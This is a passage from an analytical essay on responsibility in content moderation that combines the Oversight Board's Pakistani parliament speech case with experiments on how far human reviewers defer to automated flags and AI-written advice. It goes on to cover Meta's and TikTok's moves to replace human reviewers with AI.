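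*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. A moderator might have to decide whether to keep a video that proves a murder when the victim's family begs her to delete it. She will feel that she has wronged somebody whatever she does, and leaving the choice to software could spare her that. But somebody would have to write the rule the software applies, and that person could feel just as bad.

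### The Pakistani parliament speech

A real case shows how a platform's decision passes through many hands. In May 2023, a few days after the arrest of former prime minister Imran Khan, a politician from Balochistan told Pakistan's parliament that the country would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". He compared the hangings to a legend about human sacrifices that calmed the flooding Nile, and he counted himself among the guilty. A small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video of the speech on Facebook, where people shared it about 20,000 times.

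The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes what happened next. The table adds what the people at each stage had the power to change.

| Stage | What happened | What people there could change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Meta banned threats of deadly violence but allowed reporting on them; the exception was only in its internal guidelines | Meta's policy staff could change or publish the exception |
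| Automated detection | Software reported the post 45 times between June and September 2023 | Meta's engineers and managers could change what the software reported and how often |
| First human review | A reviewer found no violation | The reviewer could decide on this post |
| Second human review | Another reviewer found a violation | The reviewer could decide on this post, subject to the next stage |
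| Cross-check, a programme of extra review for certain accounts | The post stayed up while it waited for a further look | The people running the programme could decide which accounts got this protection |
| Expert review | Meta's policy and subject specialists found no violation | The specialists could settle Meta's decision, using more context |
| Oversight Board | The Board agreed in April 2024 that the post should stay up | The Board could bind Meta on this post, but only recommend changes to its rules or systems |

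Neither reviewer obviously deferred to the software. One decided against it and cleared the post, and the other may have read the post carefully before agreeing with it. The outlet's caption repeated the line about hanging officials, and Meta told the Board that reviewers working at scale can find it hard to tell a credible threat from heated rhetoric. Meta's specialists concluded that this was political exaggeration only after the case was escalated to them.

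The Board thought the outcome was right, so no one had a wrongful removal to answer for. But the post stayed up partly because the outlet was in cross-check. Without that protection, the second reviewer's decision would presumably have led to its removal, no more than four months after another reviewer had cleared it.

It would be unfair to blame the second reviewer alone for that imagined removal. Suppose that each reviewer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly removing a particular post, that reviewers judge independently, and that a single decision to remove the post is enough. The chance that it comes down after *n* reviews is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 percent after one review and about 10 percent after two. If all 45 reports had gone to reviewers, the chance would have been about 90 percent, even though each reviewer was careful.

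This is a version of Thompson's problem that could be found with a spreadsheet. Each reviewer sees the post only once, so none of them can see the 90 percent. Whoever decides whether a cleared post can return to the queue can both see it and change it. They are therefore responsible for the accumulated risk, even though no reviewer is to blame for more than a small part of it.

The Board asked Meta 18 questions but made no new recommendation. It restated an earlier recommendation that Meta develop a way to evaluate its work on elections, and made none about the repeated reports. Meta then closed the case with no further updates. The Board could have asked who at Meta was in charge of posts that reviewers had already cleared.

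An earlier case shows what can happen without the extra protection. In 2022 the Oversight Board considered a news report in Urdu that mentioned the Taliban. Two reviewers had wrongly removed it, although Meta's rules allowed reporting on terrorist organisations. Meta told the Board that it couldn't explain the reviewers' decisions, because moderators didn't have to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation. The post then went into a system for finding wrongful removals. According to the Board, Meta had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers to that system, and none of them ever looked at the post. Meta restored it only after the Board picked the case.

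The news outlet wasn't on a list that guaranteed review by Meta's own employees before any removal. The Oversight Board thought the post would probably have stayed up if the outlet had been on the list. People at Meta made that list and decided how many Urdu speakers to assign, though they were hard to identify from outside.

There was no record of the two reviewers' reasons, so nobody could tell whether they had misread the post, misunderstood the exception or followed an earlier decision. Meta could have avoided this moral accountability gap by asking moderators to write a sentence explaining their decisions on posts from news outlets.

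### Experiments on feeling responsible and being blamed

Being responsible is different from feeling responsible or being blamed. But if sharing a decision with a machine makes people feel less responsible, they may take less care. The experiments below involved games, doctors and drivers, not content moderators.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, used a version of the dictator game, in which one side divides some money and the other has to accept the result. Either two people or a person and a computer made the decision jointly. People who shared the decision with a computer did not feel less responsible or less guilty than people who shared it with another person. Sharing it with a computer had a small, statistically insignificant effect on their choices.

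This counts against the idea that a machine partner relieves people of responsibility more than a human partner does. It doesn't rule out a small effect, and because it only compares the two kinds of partner, it leaves open whether sharing a decision with anyone reduces responsibility. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues suggests that having no real choice matters more, since participants felt less responsible when the system left them only one action.

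*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies of cheating with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls, and higher numbers earned more money. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75 percent were honest when they gave a program explicit rules for reporting. Fewer than 20 percent were honest when they only set the program a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

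The last two figures are the useful comparison here because a program did the reporting in both cases. People cheated far more when they could get the result they wanted without spelling it out. They didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but the machines were much more likely to follow a fully dishonest instruction. A moderator confirming a flag gains nothing from a lie, so the study offers little evidence about her. It may be more relevant to a manager who can tell engineers to "reduce violent content by a fifth" without having to write down how many protest videos that will remove.

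Observers, meanwhile, seem ready to blame the person. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both had made an error, participants blamed the human more than the machine, which is how one would expect a moral crumple zone to form.

Following a machine's advice sometimes protects people from blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected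 advice to give unusual care got no similar benefit.

If moderation worked the same way, a reviewer would be safest from blame when she agreed with a tool that recommended the usual decision, and overriding the tool would protect her less than she might hope. This is speculative, because a supervisor with an accuracy target judges differently from a member of the public reading about a doctor. But these results give little support to the idea that blame disappears when a machine is involved. In both studies, members of the public still had a person to judge, and in the car crashes they judged that person more harshly than the machine.

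### Telling a true gap from a failure to assign responsibility

Thompson cites the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an investigation that left out the people responsible. Its members deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and their report used phrases such as "information was not shared". Readers couldn't learn who had failed to share it or whose job needed to change.

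A platform that writes "your post was removed in error" leaves people out in the same way. Whether there is a true culpability gap depends on two questions about the people at each stage. Could they have known, with reasonable effort, that this kind of mistake was likely? And could they have done something about it, or asked someone who could? If both answers are yes for anyone, there was someone to hold responsible and the organisation failed to do so. There is a gap only if at least one answer is no for each person, including those who decided earlier what the others would know and be able to do.

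Such cases probably do occur. For example, an extremist group might adopt the title of an old love song as a code word overnight, and by morning a well-tested classifier might have deleted hundreds of posts by people mourning the singer. Nobody had reason to expect this, and no sensible amount of testing would have caught it. By the next day, however, complaints have arrived, and anyone who can read them and change the setting can no longer claim ignorance. The responsibility gap therefore lasts roughly until the complaints reach somebody with the power to act. If the platform has arranged things so that they never reach such a person, that arrangement is also somebody's decision.

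The mourners can fairly expect an explanation even on the first morning. Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, propose that people involved with a system voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they aren't strictly to blame for. A platform's head of moderation could do this by explaining the deletions and restoring the posts. An apology alone would not be enough. Thompson observes that political leaders who announce that they "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the announcement often ends the search for whoever was at fault.

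Thompson proposes giving named people the job of watching how an organisation works and correcting its faults. He admits the irony of answering the problem of many hands by adding more hands, though with clearer duties. Meta could put one of these people in charge of posts that return to the queue after a reviewer has cleared them. Then, if software reported another parliamentary speech 45 times, it would be clear who should have noticed.

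## How far moderators follow automated flags and advice

The four views disagree about who is responsible when a reviewer defers to an automated tool, a question that would matter less if reviewers seldom deferred. Platforms publish almost nothing about how often this happens. The best evidence comes from one large study of Wikipedia's volunteers and several experiments, most of them on people who don't moderate for a living.

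### Agreement and deference

A moderator who confirms 95 of every 100 flags may be deferring to the tool, or the tool may be right that often. Wagner's test of how often a moderator disagrees with the tool therefore can't show on its own whether she is deferring to it.

Suppose two judges work separately on posts that either break a rule or don't, and each is right 90 percent of the time. They are both right on 81 percent of posts (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82 percent even though neither knows what the other decided.

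The two judges agree even more if they find the same posts hard. If 80 posts in 100 are so easy that both always get them right, and both guess on the other 20, each is still right 90 percent of the time, but they now agree on 90 percent of posts.

To detect deference, an experimenter has to vary the advice while keeping the content the same. For example, she could show the Casablanca clip to 200 moderators and put the label "violent content, 0.83" beside it for only half of them. If 70 of the 100 who saw the label removed the clip, compared with 50 of the 100 who didn't see it, the label changed the outcome for about 20 moderators in 100.

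A researcher could also give some moderators correct advice and others wrong advice. Suppose a reviewer copies the tool on a share *d* of posts and judges the rest herself, with accuracy *a*. She is right on *d* + (1 − *d*)*a* of posts when the tool is right and (1 − *d*)*a* when it is wrong, a difference of *d*. So a reviewer who scores 90 percent with correct advice and 60 percent with wrong advice, on equally hard posts, behaves as if she copied the tool on 30 percent of them. This difference is a useful but simplified measure, because advice can influence a judgement without replacing it.

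A large gap doesn't prove that the moderator did anything wrong. *Automation bias* means relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it, and how much reliance is too much depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the moderator. If the tool is much more accurate, a moderator who follows it will repeat its mistakes but may still make fewer mistakes than she would alone.

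Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use a scheme from earlier research that sorts decisions by whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed it. The scheme is helpful because a single accuracy figure doesn't show why a reviewer's accuracy rose. She may have become better at spotting the tool's mistakes, or she may have started agreeing with everything a good tool recommends.

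### Coloured dots on Wikipedia

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied the tool RCFilters on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. RCFilters puts coloured dots beside entries in the list of recent edits. The colours depend on a score from ORES, a machine-learning system that estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". Editors choose whether to turn the tool on, and they see only orange and red dots unless they change the settings. The dots don't undo edits, so a person has to do that.

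Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so TeBlunthuis and his co-authors compared edits scored just above and just below each threshold. Suppose the orange dots begin at a score of 0.60 (an invented number). An edit scored 0.601 gets a dot and one scored 0.599 doesn't, but the two are probably about equally bad. If reverts jump at 0.60, the dot is the likely cause. Economists also use this method, called regression discontinuity.

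The researchers took edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold, fitted a trend line on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the threshold. The thresholds differed between editions and changed over time, so the researchers used server logs to work out which one applied to each edit. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia. The last column follows from the other two, assuming that a dot never stops anyone from reverting an edit.

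| Dot | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it | Share of reverts just above it that the dot caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5.6% | 17% | About 67% |
| Orange | 25% | 47% | About 47% |
| Red | 73% | 80% | About 9% |

The coloured dot had a large effect. Editors reverted 22 more of every 100 edits just above the orange threshold than they would have without the dot. The effect on editors who saw the dot was probably larger, because the figures also include reverts by people who had never turned the tool on.

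The red result is the least reliable of the three. On some editions, bots revert edits that score above the red threshold, so part of the rise from 73 to 80 percent may not involve human decisions.

Editors clearly didn't treat the dots as instructions to undo an edit. Just above the thresholds, 83% of edits at the yellow level and 53% at the orange level were still in place two days later. But some of these edits may have survived because nobody looked at them.

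ORES was also simple by current standards, built from decision trees. The sizes of these jumps apply to an older generation of moderation tools, and an editor might respond quite differently to a language model's verdict that comes with a fluent written explanation.

### Attention or judgement

An editor reverts an edit only after looking at it and deciding against it, so the revert rate is the share of edits editors look at multiplied by the share of those they reject. A dot could raise either share.

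Suppose that without an orange dot, editors look at 50 of every 100 edits and revert half of them, making 25 reverts. With the dot, they look at 94 and still revert half, making 47. In this example, the dot leads editors to check more edits but doesn't affect how they judge the ones they check.

Now suppose that editors look at 94 of the 100 edits whether or not the dot appears. Without it they reject about 27 percent of those, and with it 50 percent. The totals are again 25 and 47, but here the dot changes their decisions on edits they would have read anyway. TeBlunthuis and his co-authors counted reverts and had no record of who had looked at which edits, so they can't separate the two explanations.

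The difference matters a great deal for responsibility. An editor who notices an edit because of its orange dot may still judge it carefully, leaving the tool at most the choice of what she reads, but an editor who rejects an edit because of the dot has let the tool decide. Paid moderators have to decide on everything in their queue, so a label can't draw their attention to a clip they wouldn't otherwise have seen. The Wikipedia figures therefore don't show how strongly such a label would sway their decisions.

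If editors blindly followed wrong flags, other people should undo their reverts more often. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore looked for disputed reverts, those undone by someone other than the reverter or the original author. For edits by people without an account, the share of reverts that were disputed fell slightly, from 3.08 to 2.81 percent at the orange threshold and from 3.33 to 2.92 percent at the red one. They found no clear change at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for registered editors without a user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile).

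This is mildly reassuring about the quality of the extra reverts, but the total number of disputed reverts still rose because editors reverted many more edits. For every 1,000 edits by unregistered people just below the orange threshold, editors reverted about 335, and about 10 of those reverts were disputed. Just above it, they reverted about 502, and about 14 of those were disputed, a slightly smaller share.

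Third editors are an imperfect check, too. They may see the same orange dot, and a wrong revert that nobody notices counts as undisputed.

### Flags and other shortcuts

Wikipedia's editors had shortcuts for judging edits before they had the dots that flag edits automatically. The list of recent edits shows whether each one came from a registered account or only an internet address, and the colour of a link shows whether the editor has a user page. De Laat has argued that patrollers rely too heavily on these signs. TeBlunthuis and colleagues asked whether the dots increased or reduced that reliance.

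| Threshold | Editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Just below the score at which an edit gets an orange dot, editors reverted edits by unregistered people more than twice as often as similarly scored edits by registered people, a gap of 18 percentage points. Just above that score, the gap was about 6 points, because the dot led editors to revert far more edits by registered people.

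User pages gave the opposite result. At the yellow threshold, the gap between editors without a page and editors with one grew from less than 2 points to almost 11. At the red threshold, the dot also had a stronger effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones. The researchers suggest that flags may replace some shortcuts and reinforce others, but they can't predict which will happen. They also can't rule out that edits with equal scores differed in quality between the groups. ORES was biased against unregistered editors and, to a lesser extent, against editors without user pages.

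Without the automated flags, some of the Wikipedia editors would probably have judged edits by a glance at the username rather than by careful thought. Deferring to the flags may therefore be an improvement, at least for careful newcomers who never registered an account.

The thresholds are harder to defend. An edit just below the orange threshold had a 25 percent chance of removal, while a nearly identical edit just above it had a 47 percent chance. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether designers should use thresholds this way, and prefer Huggle's ranked list to marking every edit above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides which edits get the extra scrutiny and, by Davies's law, is accountable for it.

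### GPT-3's arguments and 2,400 crowdworkers

Unlike a dot, a language model can give a reviewer a whole paragraph of explanation. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested how persuasive such explanations are in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States through two websites for paid online tasks and asked them to rate how hateful 100 tweets were, from 1 to 5. Some people saw only the tweet, while others first read an explanation by GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

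The researchers told GPT-3 to write two explanations for each tweet, one of why it was hateful and one of why it wasn't. This is a good test of deference because the tweet stays the same while the advice reverses.

One tweet said, roughly, that people should ban the Nazis before worrying about what its author posted. GPT-3 generated two explanations for it. One was that the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology, and the other was that it wasn't hateful because the author was only making a suggestion. Three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three others who read that it was hateful rated it 4, 1 and 4, and three who read that it wasn't rated it 2, 1 and 1.

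The averages moved in the same way. Tweets that the original dataset labelled non-hateful averaged 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 with a short argument that they were hateful and 2.73 with a short argument that they weren't. For tweets labelled hateful, a short argument that they were hateful made no difference, presumably because most people already considered them hateful. The opposite argument lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57.

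Wang and colleagues' best-known finding is that the explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of the tweets. The researchers counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority view of three people who had read an explanation differed from the majority view of three other people who hadn't.

Some of those differences would have appeared without GPT-3. Suppose seven people in ten would call a tweet hateful. A panel of three will call it hateful about 78 percent of the time, so two panels will disagree about 34 percent of the time. If nine people in ten would call it hateful, two panels will disagree about 5 percent of the time. If half the tweets were of each kind, two panels would disagree on about 20 percent of them even if nobody read an explanation.

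Those proportions are invented, but the worry is realistic because the dataset's original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets. Wang and colleagues didn't report results from a second panel that saw no explanations, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect. The 20 percent figure is therefore poor evidence of how many mistakes GPT-3 caused. The change in average ratings is much better evidence, since ratings generally moved in the direction GPT-3's explanations supported.

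### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

Professional moderators reacted differently in an experiment a year later. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw 800 posts with nothing added, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and labelled. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be labelled as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

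The general policy rule didn't change the moderators' speed. Highlighting saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of the average time of about 18 seconds. A moderator with a target of 900 posts a day would save about 20 minutes. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. The three slower moderators had all seen the highlighted posts first, when they were still getting used to the material.

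The researchers took the highlighting from a dataset rather than a real tool, and added mistakes on purpose. In each set of 800 posts, 640 broke the policy and had a correct explanation. Another 80 broke the policy but had a wrong explanation, and the remaining 80 didn't break it, although the explanation implied they did.

Overall accuracy couldn't show whether moderators were simply confirming every post. Doing so would have been right 90 percent of the time, close to the best score that any of the 25 moderators achieved without explanations (about 92 percent). But Calabrese and colleagues also separately checked accuracy on the 80 permitted posts, which matter most for measuring deference, and on the 80 posts with wrong explanations. They found no significant change on either set.

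In a survey afterwards, 60 percent of the moderators said they had used the highlighting consistently, and 84 percent preferred it to the alternatives. Some complained about its mistakes and stressed that they still had to read the whole post for context. Only 8 percent consistently used the general policy rule, and most looked at it only when in doubt.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

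Training is the obvious explanation. Snapchat's moderators apply a policy every day and many will know it by heart, so they can check a wrong label against a rule they remember. Wang's crowdworkers had only a one-sentence definition of hatefulness. Calabrese and colleagues also make this comparison, and add that non-professionals often change their minds about whether a post is toxic even without new information.

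But the tasks also differed. The moderators judged whether a post broke a policy, yes or no, while the crowdworkers rated tweets on a scale from 1 to 5, and it takes much less to move someone from a 3 to a 4 than from "no" to "yes". Many of the tweets were also hard cases by design.

The advice may matter most because its errors are harder to spot. GPT-3 wrote persuasive arguments for whatever conclusion the researchers requested, while the highlighting pointed to words in the post. A moderator can quickly reject a "threat" label on a phrase that isn't a threat, but needs longer to see what is wrong with a fluent paragraph about the poster's attitude to Nazism, especially without knowing the background. Research on other decisions supports this. In their review of it, Mishra and colleagues report that whether people can check a claim for themselves is a better predictor of how they rely on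 AI than whether they get an explanation.

Low statistical power could also hide some deference among the moderators, though probably not much. Together they made 2,000 decisions about permitted posts in each condition. If they were right about 70 percent of the time, a fall of roughly three percentage points would normally be statistically significant, though the true threshold is somewhat higher because they all judged the same posts. A fall of ten or twenty points would have been hard to miss. But if one moderator dropped from 70 to 60 percent on her 80 permitted posts, the change couldn't be distinguished from chance, and a more suspicious colleague could have offset it in the total.

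A bigger gap in the Snapchat experiment is that it didn't compare flagged posts with unflagged ones. Moderators know from their ordinary work that posts reach them because something looked wrong, and nine in ten of the posts in the experiment did break the policy. The experiment measured what an explanation adds to that suspicion, so a moderator inclined to defer to flags could have done so equally in all three conditions.

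No experiment has yet given GPT-3's arguments to Snapchat's moderators, or the highlighting to crowdworkers, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from training. Both studies are also dated. Calabrese and colleagues imagined a highlighting tool that was right 90 percent of the time, which was better than anything available to them, and GPT-3 is now several generations old.

### Wrong suggestions to people reporting posts

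Newer experiments use better tools, but their participants still aren't professional moderators. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied the people who report posts for review. They analysed the choices of 450 people in Germany who were shown an imitation social-media feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. Participants had to report the illegal posts and choose the provision of German law that each one broke. They could earn a bonus for choosing correctly and explaining their choice well.

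An AI assistant suggested a provision to one group of 150 participants and gave a short reason for it. The two illegal posts were variants of the same case, and the suggestion was right for one and wrong for the other. Participants chose correctly 86.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46.0 percent when it was wrong.

By the gauge described earlier, that gap means they behaved as if they copied the assistant on about 41 percent of posts and were right on about 78 percent of the rest. (In another group, which saw arguments for and against several provisions, the gap was only 8 points.)

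Lack of time can't explain much of this. People in the first group took a median of almost three and a half minutes per decision when the suggestion was correct, far longer than commercial moderators get. Even if moderators had no quota and could take more time, they might therefore still follow many wrong suggestions.

The assistant's plausible mistakes misled people most. For a post that called refugees an infestation, the right provision was incitement to hatred. A near miss would be to suggest incitement to crime, and an irrelevant suggestion would be forgery of data. The odds of choosing the right provision were about ten times as high after an irrelevant suggestion as after a near miss. So people checked the advice at least enough to notice when it was absurd. But a good tool makes fewer absurd mistakes, and its remaining mistakes are the plausible kind that people miss.

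Sekwenz and colleagues also had trained raters score the reasons participants wrote for their reports. The scores were not reliably lower when the AI had been wrong. People can evidently follow bad advice and still write a respectable justification for it, so a written reason is weak evidence that a reviewer reached the decision independently.

These participants were laypeople. Both posts were illegal, so choosing the wrong provision is a milder error than removing a permitted post. A trained moderator would know the categories better, but she would also constantly encounter near misses, because one word of a caption can determine whether a post praises violence or condemns it.

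### Advice in disputes between customers and shops

Advice can also change which other signals people trust. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review platform where ordinary users vote on whether a customer's complaint or the merchant's reply is more reasonable. Fifty people judged 70 disputes each. Half of them had advice they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had written it, drawing on the votes and reasons of Dianping's users.

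The researchers planted cues in some of the disputes, such as a mention of the platform's rules, a threat, an offer of compensation or a web link that led nowhere. When people had no advice, five of the ten kinds of cue made them favour the merchant. With several of these, this happened whichever side had used the cue, so a customer who threatened to complain could help the merchant's case.

The advice weakened most of these biases. In disputes that contained a threat, support for the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher among people with advice than among those without it. One participant said that the reasons reminded him to judge without emotion. When someone had cited the platform's rules, however, the advice strengthened the bias, and support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher with it than without it.

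Participants who received advice also began to favour the merchant when a statement contained one of the useless links. One explained that "given the verification by AI, I perceive them as more trustworthy". Nothing had been verified, because the researchers had written the advice for the original disputes and added the links afterwards. The participant credited the tool with a check it had never made, which is a different kind of deference from accepting its verdict. A moderator could easily do the same with the Casablanca clip by assuming that software that scored the video must also have checked the caption.

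This experiment is small, and its result about links is the least certain. With ten cues tested in each group, one could reach significance by chance. A bias can also be significant in one group of 25 people and not in another even if it barely differs between them. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a named human. People might trust the links just as much after advice from a colleague, in which case the result would reflect ordinary trust in advice rather than automation bias.

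### When two assessments agree

Reviewers might rely on a tool more sensibly if they could see how it reached its result. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate results for the photographs and the specifications.

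The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be correct. People followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, including when the advice was wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change what people did.

The participants' behavior was understandable, since two sources that agree are usually more reliable than one outside an experiment, and nobody had told them that these cars were an exception. Their indifference to disagreement is more surprising, because earlier studies in Mishra and colleagues' review had found that a dissenting second opinion makes people rely on an AI less, whether or not the AI is right. The same review reports that explanations tend to make people accept more advice, both correct and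 incorrect. Across this research, information about a tool more readily changes how much people trust it than helps them spot its mistakes.

Moderation tools also combine several assessments. Suppose the moderator in the earlier examples sees that two models, one analyzing the footage and the other the caption, have both flagged the Casablanca clip as glorifying violence. She will probably feel surer than she would with a single score of 0.83. But if both models were trained on the same poor labels for Maghrebi Arabic, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second flag adds hardly any reason to remove the clip.

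## Whether platform reviewers are able to disagree with the tool

Participants in most of the deference experiments could reject the advice without risking a job. A paid moderator is also allowed to reject the tool's advice, but whether she realistically can depends on how much time she has, what she can see and who will check her decision.

### Time, audits and other people's rules

Álvaro, the moderator in Bogotá, had a target of 900 videos a day. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that allows 32 seconds per video. At that pace, a moderator could watch the 20-second Casablanca clip once and have 12 seconds left to read the caption and decide. She wouldn't have time to ask a colleague what a slang word means, and a three-minute video would put her behind.

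The reviewer also has to know the current rule. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) summarises earlier research on outsourced moderators, who have to memorise complex policies that change often and apply them within seconds. A label such as "violent content" is tempting to accept in those conditions because it already names the rule.

Accuracy audits can make disagreement riskier, though they don't have to. Suppose a moderator is 80 percent sure that a flag is wrong. If the auditor always finds the truth, overriding the flag is both the right decision and the safer one for her bonus. But suppose the auditor sees the same score, is also in a hurry, and notices only half of the tool's wrong flags while upholding all the correct ones. The auditor will then mark her override as correct 40 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5), but would mark a confirmation as correct 60 percent of the time.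 Confirming a flag she believes is wrong is now safer for her bonus. At her level of confidence, this is true whenever the auditor catches fewer than 62.5 percent of the tool's wrong flags. For Álvaro, the full bonus was worth a quarter of his base salary.

Neither button lets the reviewer object to the rule or to the score that sent her the post. In a first-hand account that GenderIT published some years ago, a moderation worker writes that reviewers know the most about moderation but tend to have the least power to fix its problems. The worker describes "a huge pyramid of designers, trainers, translators, programmers and managers" between reviewers and the people who make decisions, and adds that nobody can confidently describe everything that happens after a user reports a post.

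Reviewers have some indirect influence on the tool. Meta trained its language models partly on people's earlier decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. An override may therefore eventually change the tool, but only as one training example among many, and the reviewer won't find out whether it did.

### Meta and TikTok move reviewers' work to AI

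WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes a 2025 statement in which Meta wrote that language models were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that Meta was also using them to take posts out of review queues when it was sure the posts broke no rule. This saves reviewers time but prevents them from reviewing those posts.

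Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and strengthen its own systems and workforce. The vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta says the new systems are suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as scams, where people keep changing their tactics.

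Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relays a Financial Times report from June that AI was handling half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90 percent by the end of the year. The figure refers to tasks, not staff as the headline suggests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the target applies only to some types of content. Where it does apply, the number of cases people decide would fall by 80 percent, from 500,000 to 100,000 of every million.

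Meta argues that the change improves accuracy. In its tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. This improvement weakens the case for having a hurried reviewer check every decision. But these figures are averages and may not hold for protest footage with a caption in Maghrebi Arabic. They also don't measure how well a reviewer with enough time and knowledge of the dialect would do, and that reviewer is the most likely to catch some of the software's remaining mistakes.

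Some Meta employees think the company has cut too many jobs. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* says that the 8,000 jobs Meta cut in May 2026 included some on its integrity teams, which work against harassment, incitement and disinformation. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which employees told Aisha Down of the Guardian in November that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee tried repeatedly to contact certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. Even if moderators are free to disagree with the tool, those in that position may have nobody to report the disagreement to.

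Employees also said that the software misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes legitimate posts. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but some of the increase could come from more people reporting their cases to the group. Meta denies enforcing its rules according to politics and points out that users can appeal.

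In October 2024, a TikTok spokesperson told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024) that automated technologies removed 80 percent of the content that broke TikTok's rules. In August 2025, the company put several hundred British jobs at risk, and a spokesperson spoke of "concentrating our operations in fewer locations globally", according to AFP's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025). TikTok told a parliamentary committee that the changes would "improve the speed and efficacy" of moderation, according to MLex's *TikTok defends plans to reduce content moderation staff in the UK* (2025).

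The cuts continued in 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) describes job losses in Singapore and mentions reports of others in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. TikTok also cut 250 American jobs and decided to close its Nashville office, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026). Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that the two companies' layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers.

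AI isn't the only cause, since Israel also reports that the platforms are moving some of the work elsewhere. When a job moves, a person still reviews the posts, though that person may know less about the place the posts come from. Having fewer of these jobs would also spare people distress, although EFF notes that those who train the models face a similar problem.

### How many reviewers it would take

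Staffing also determines whether a person looks at a post at all. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied this on Twitter, using all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet in a sample of 540,000, spanning eight languages, against Twitter's own policy. About 0.29 percent were hateful.

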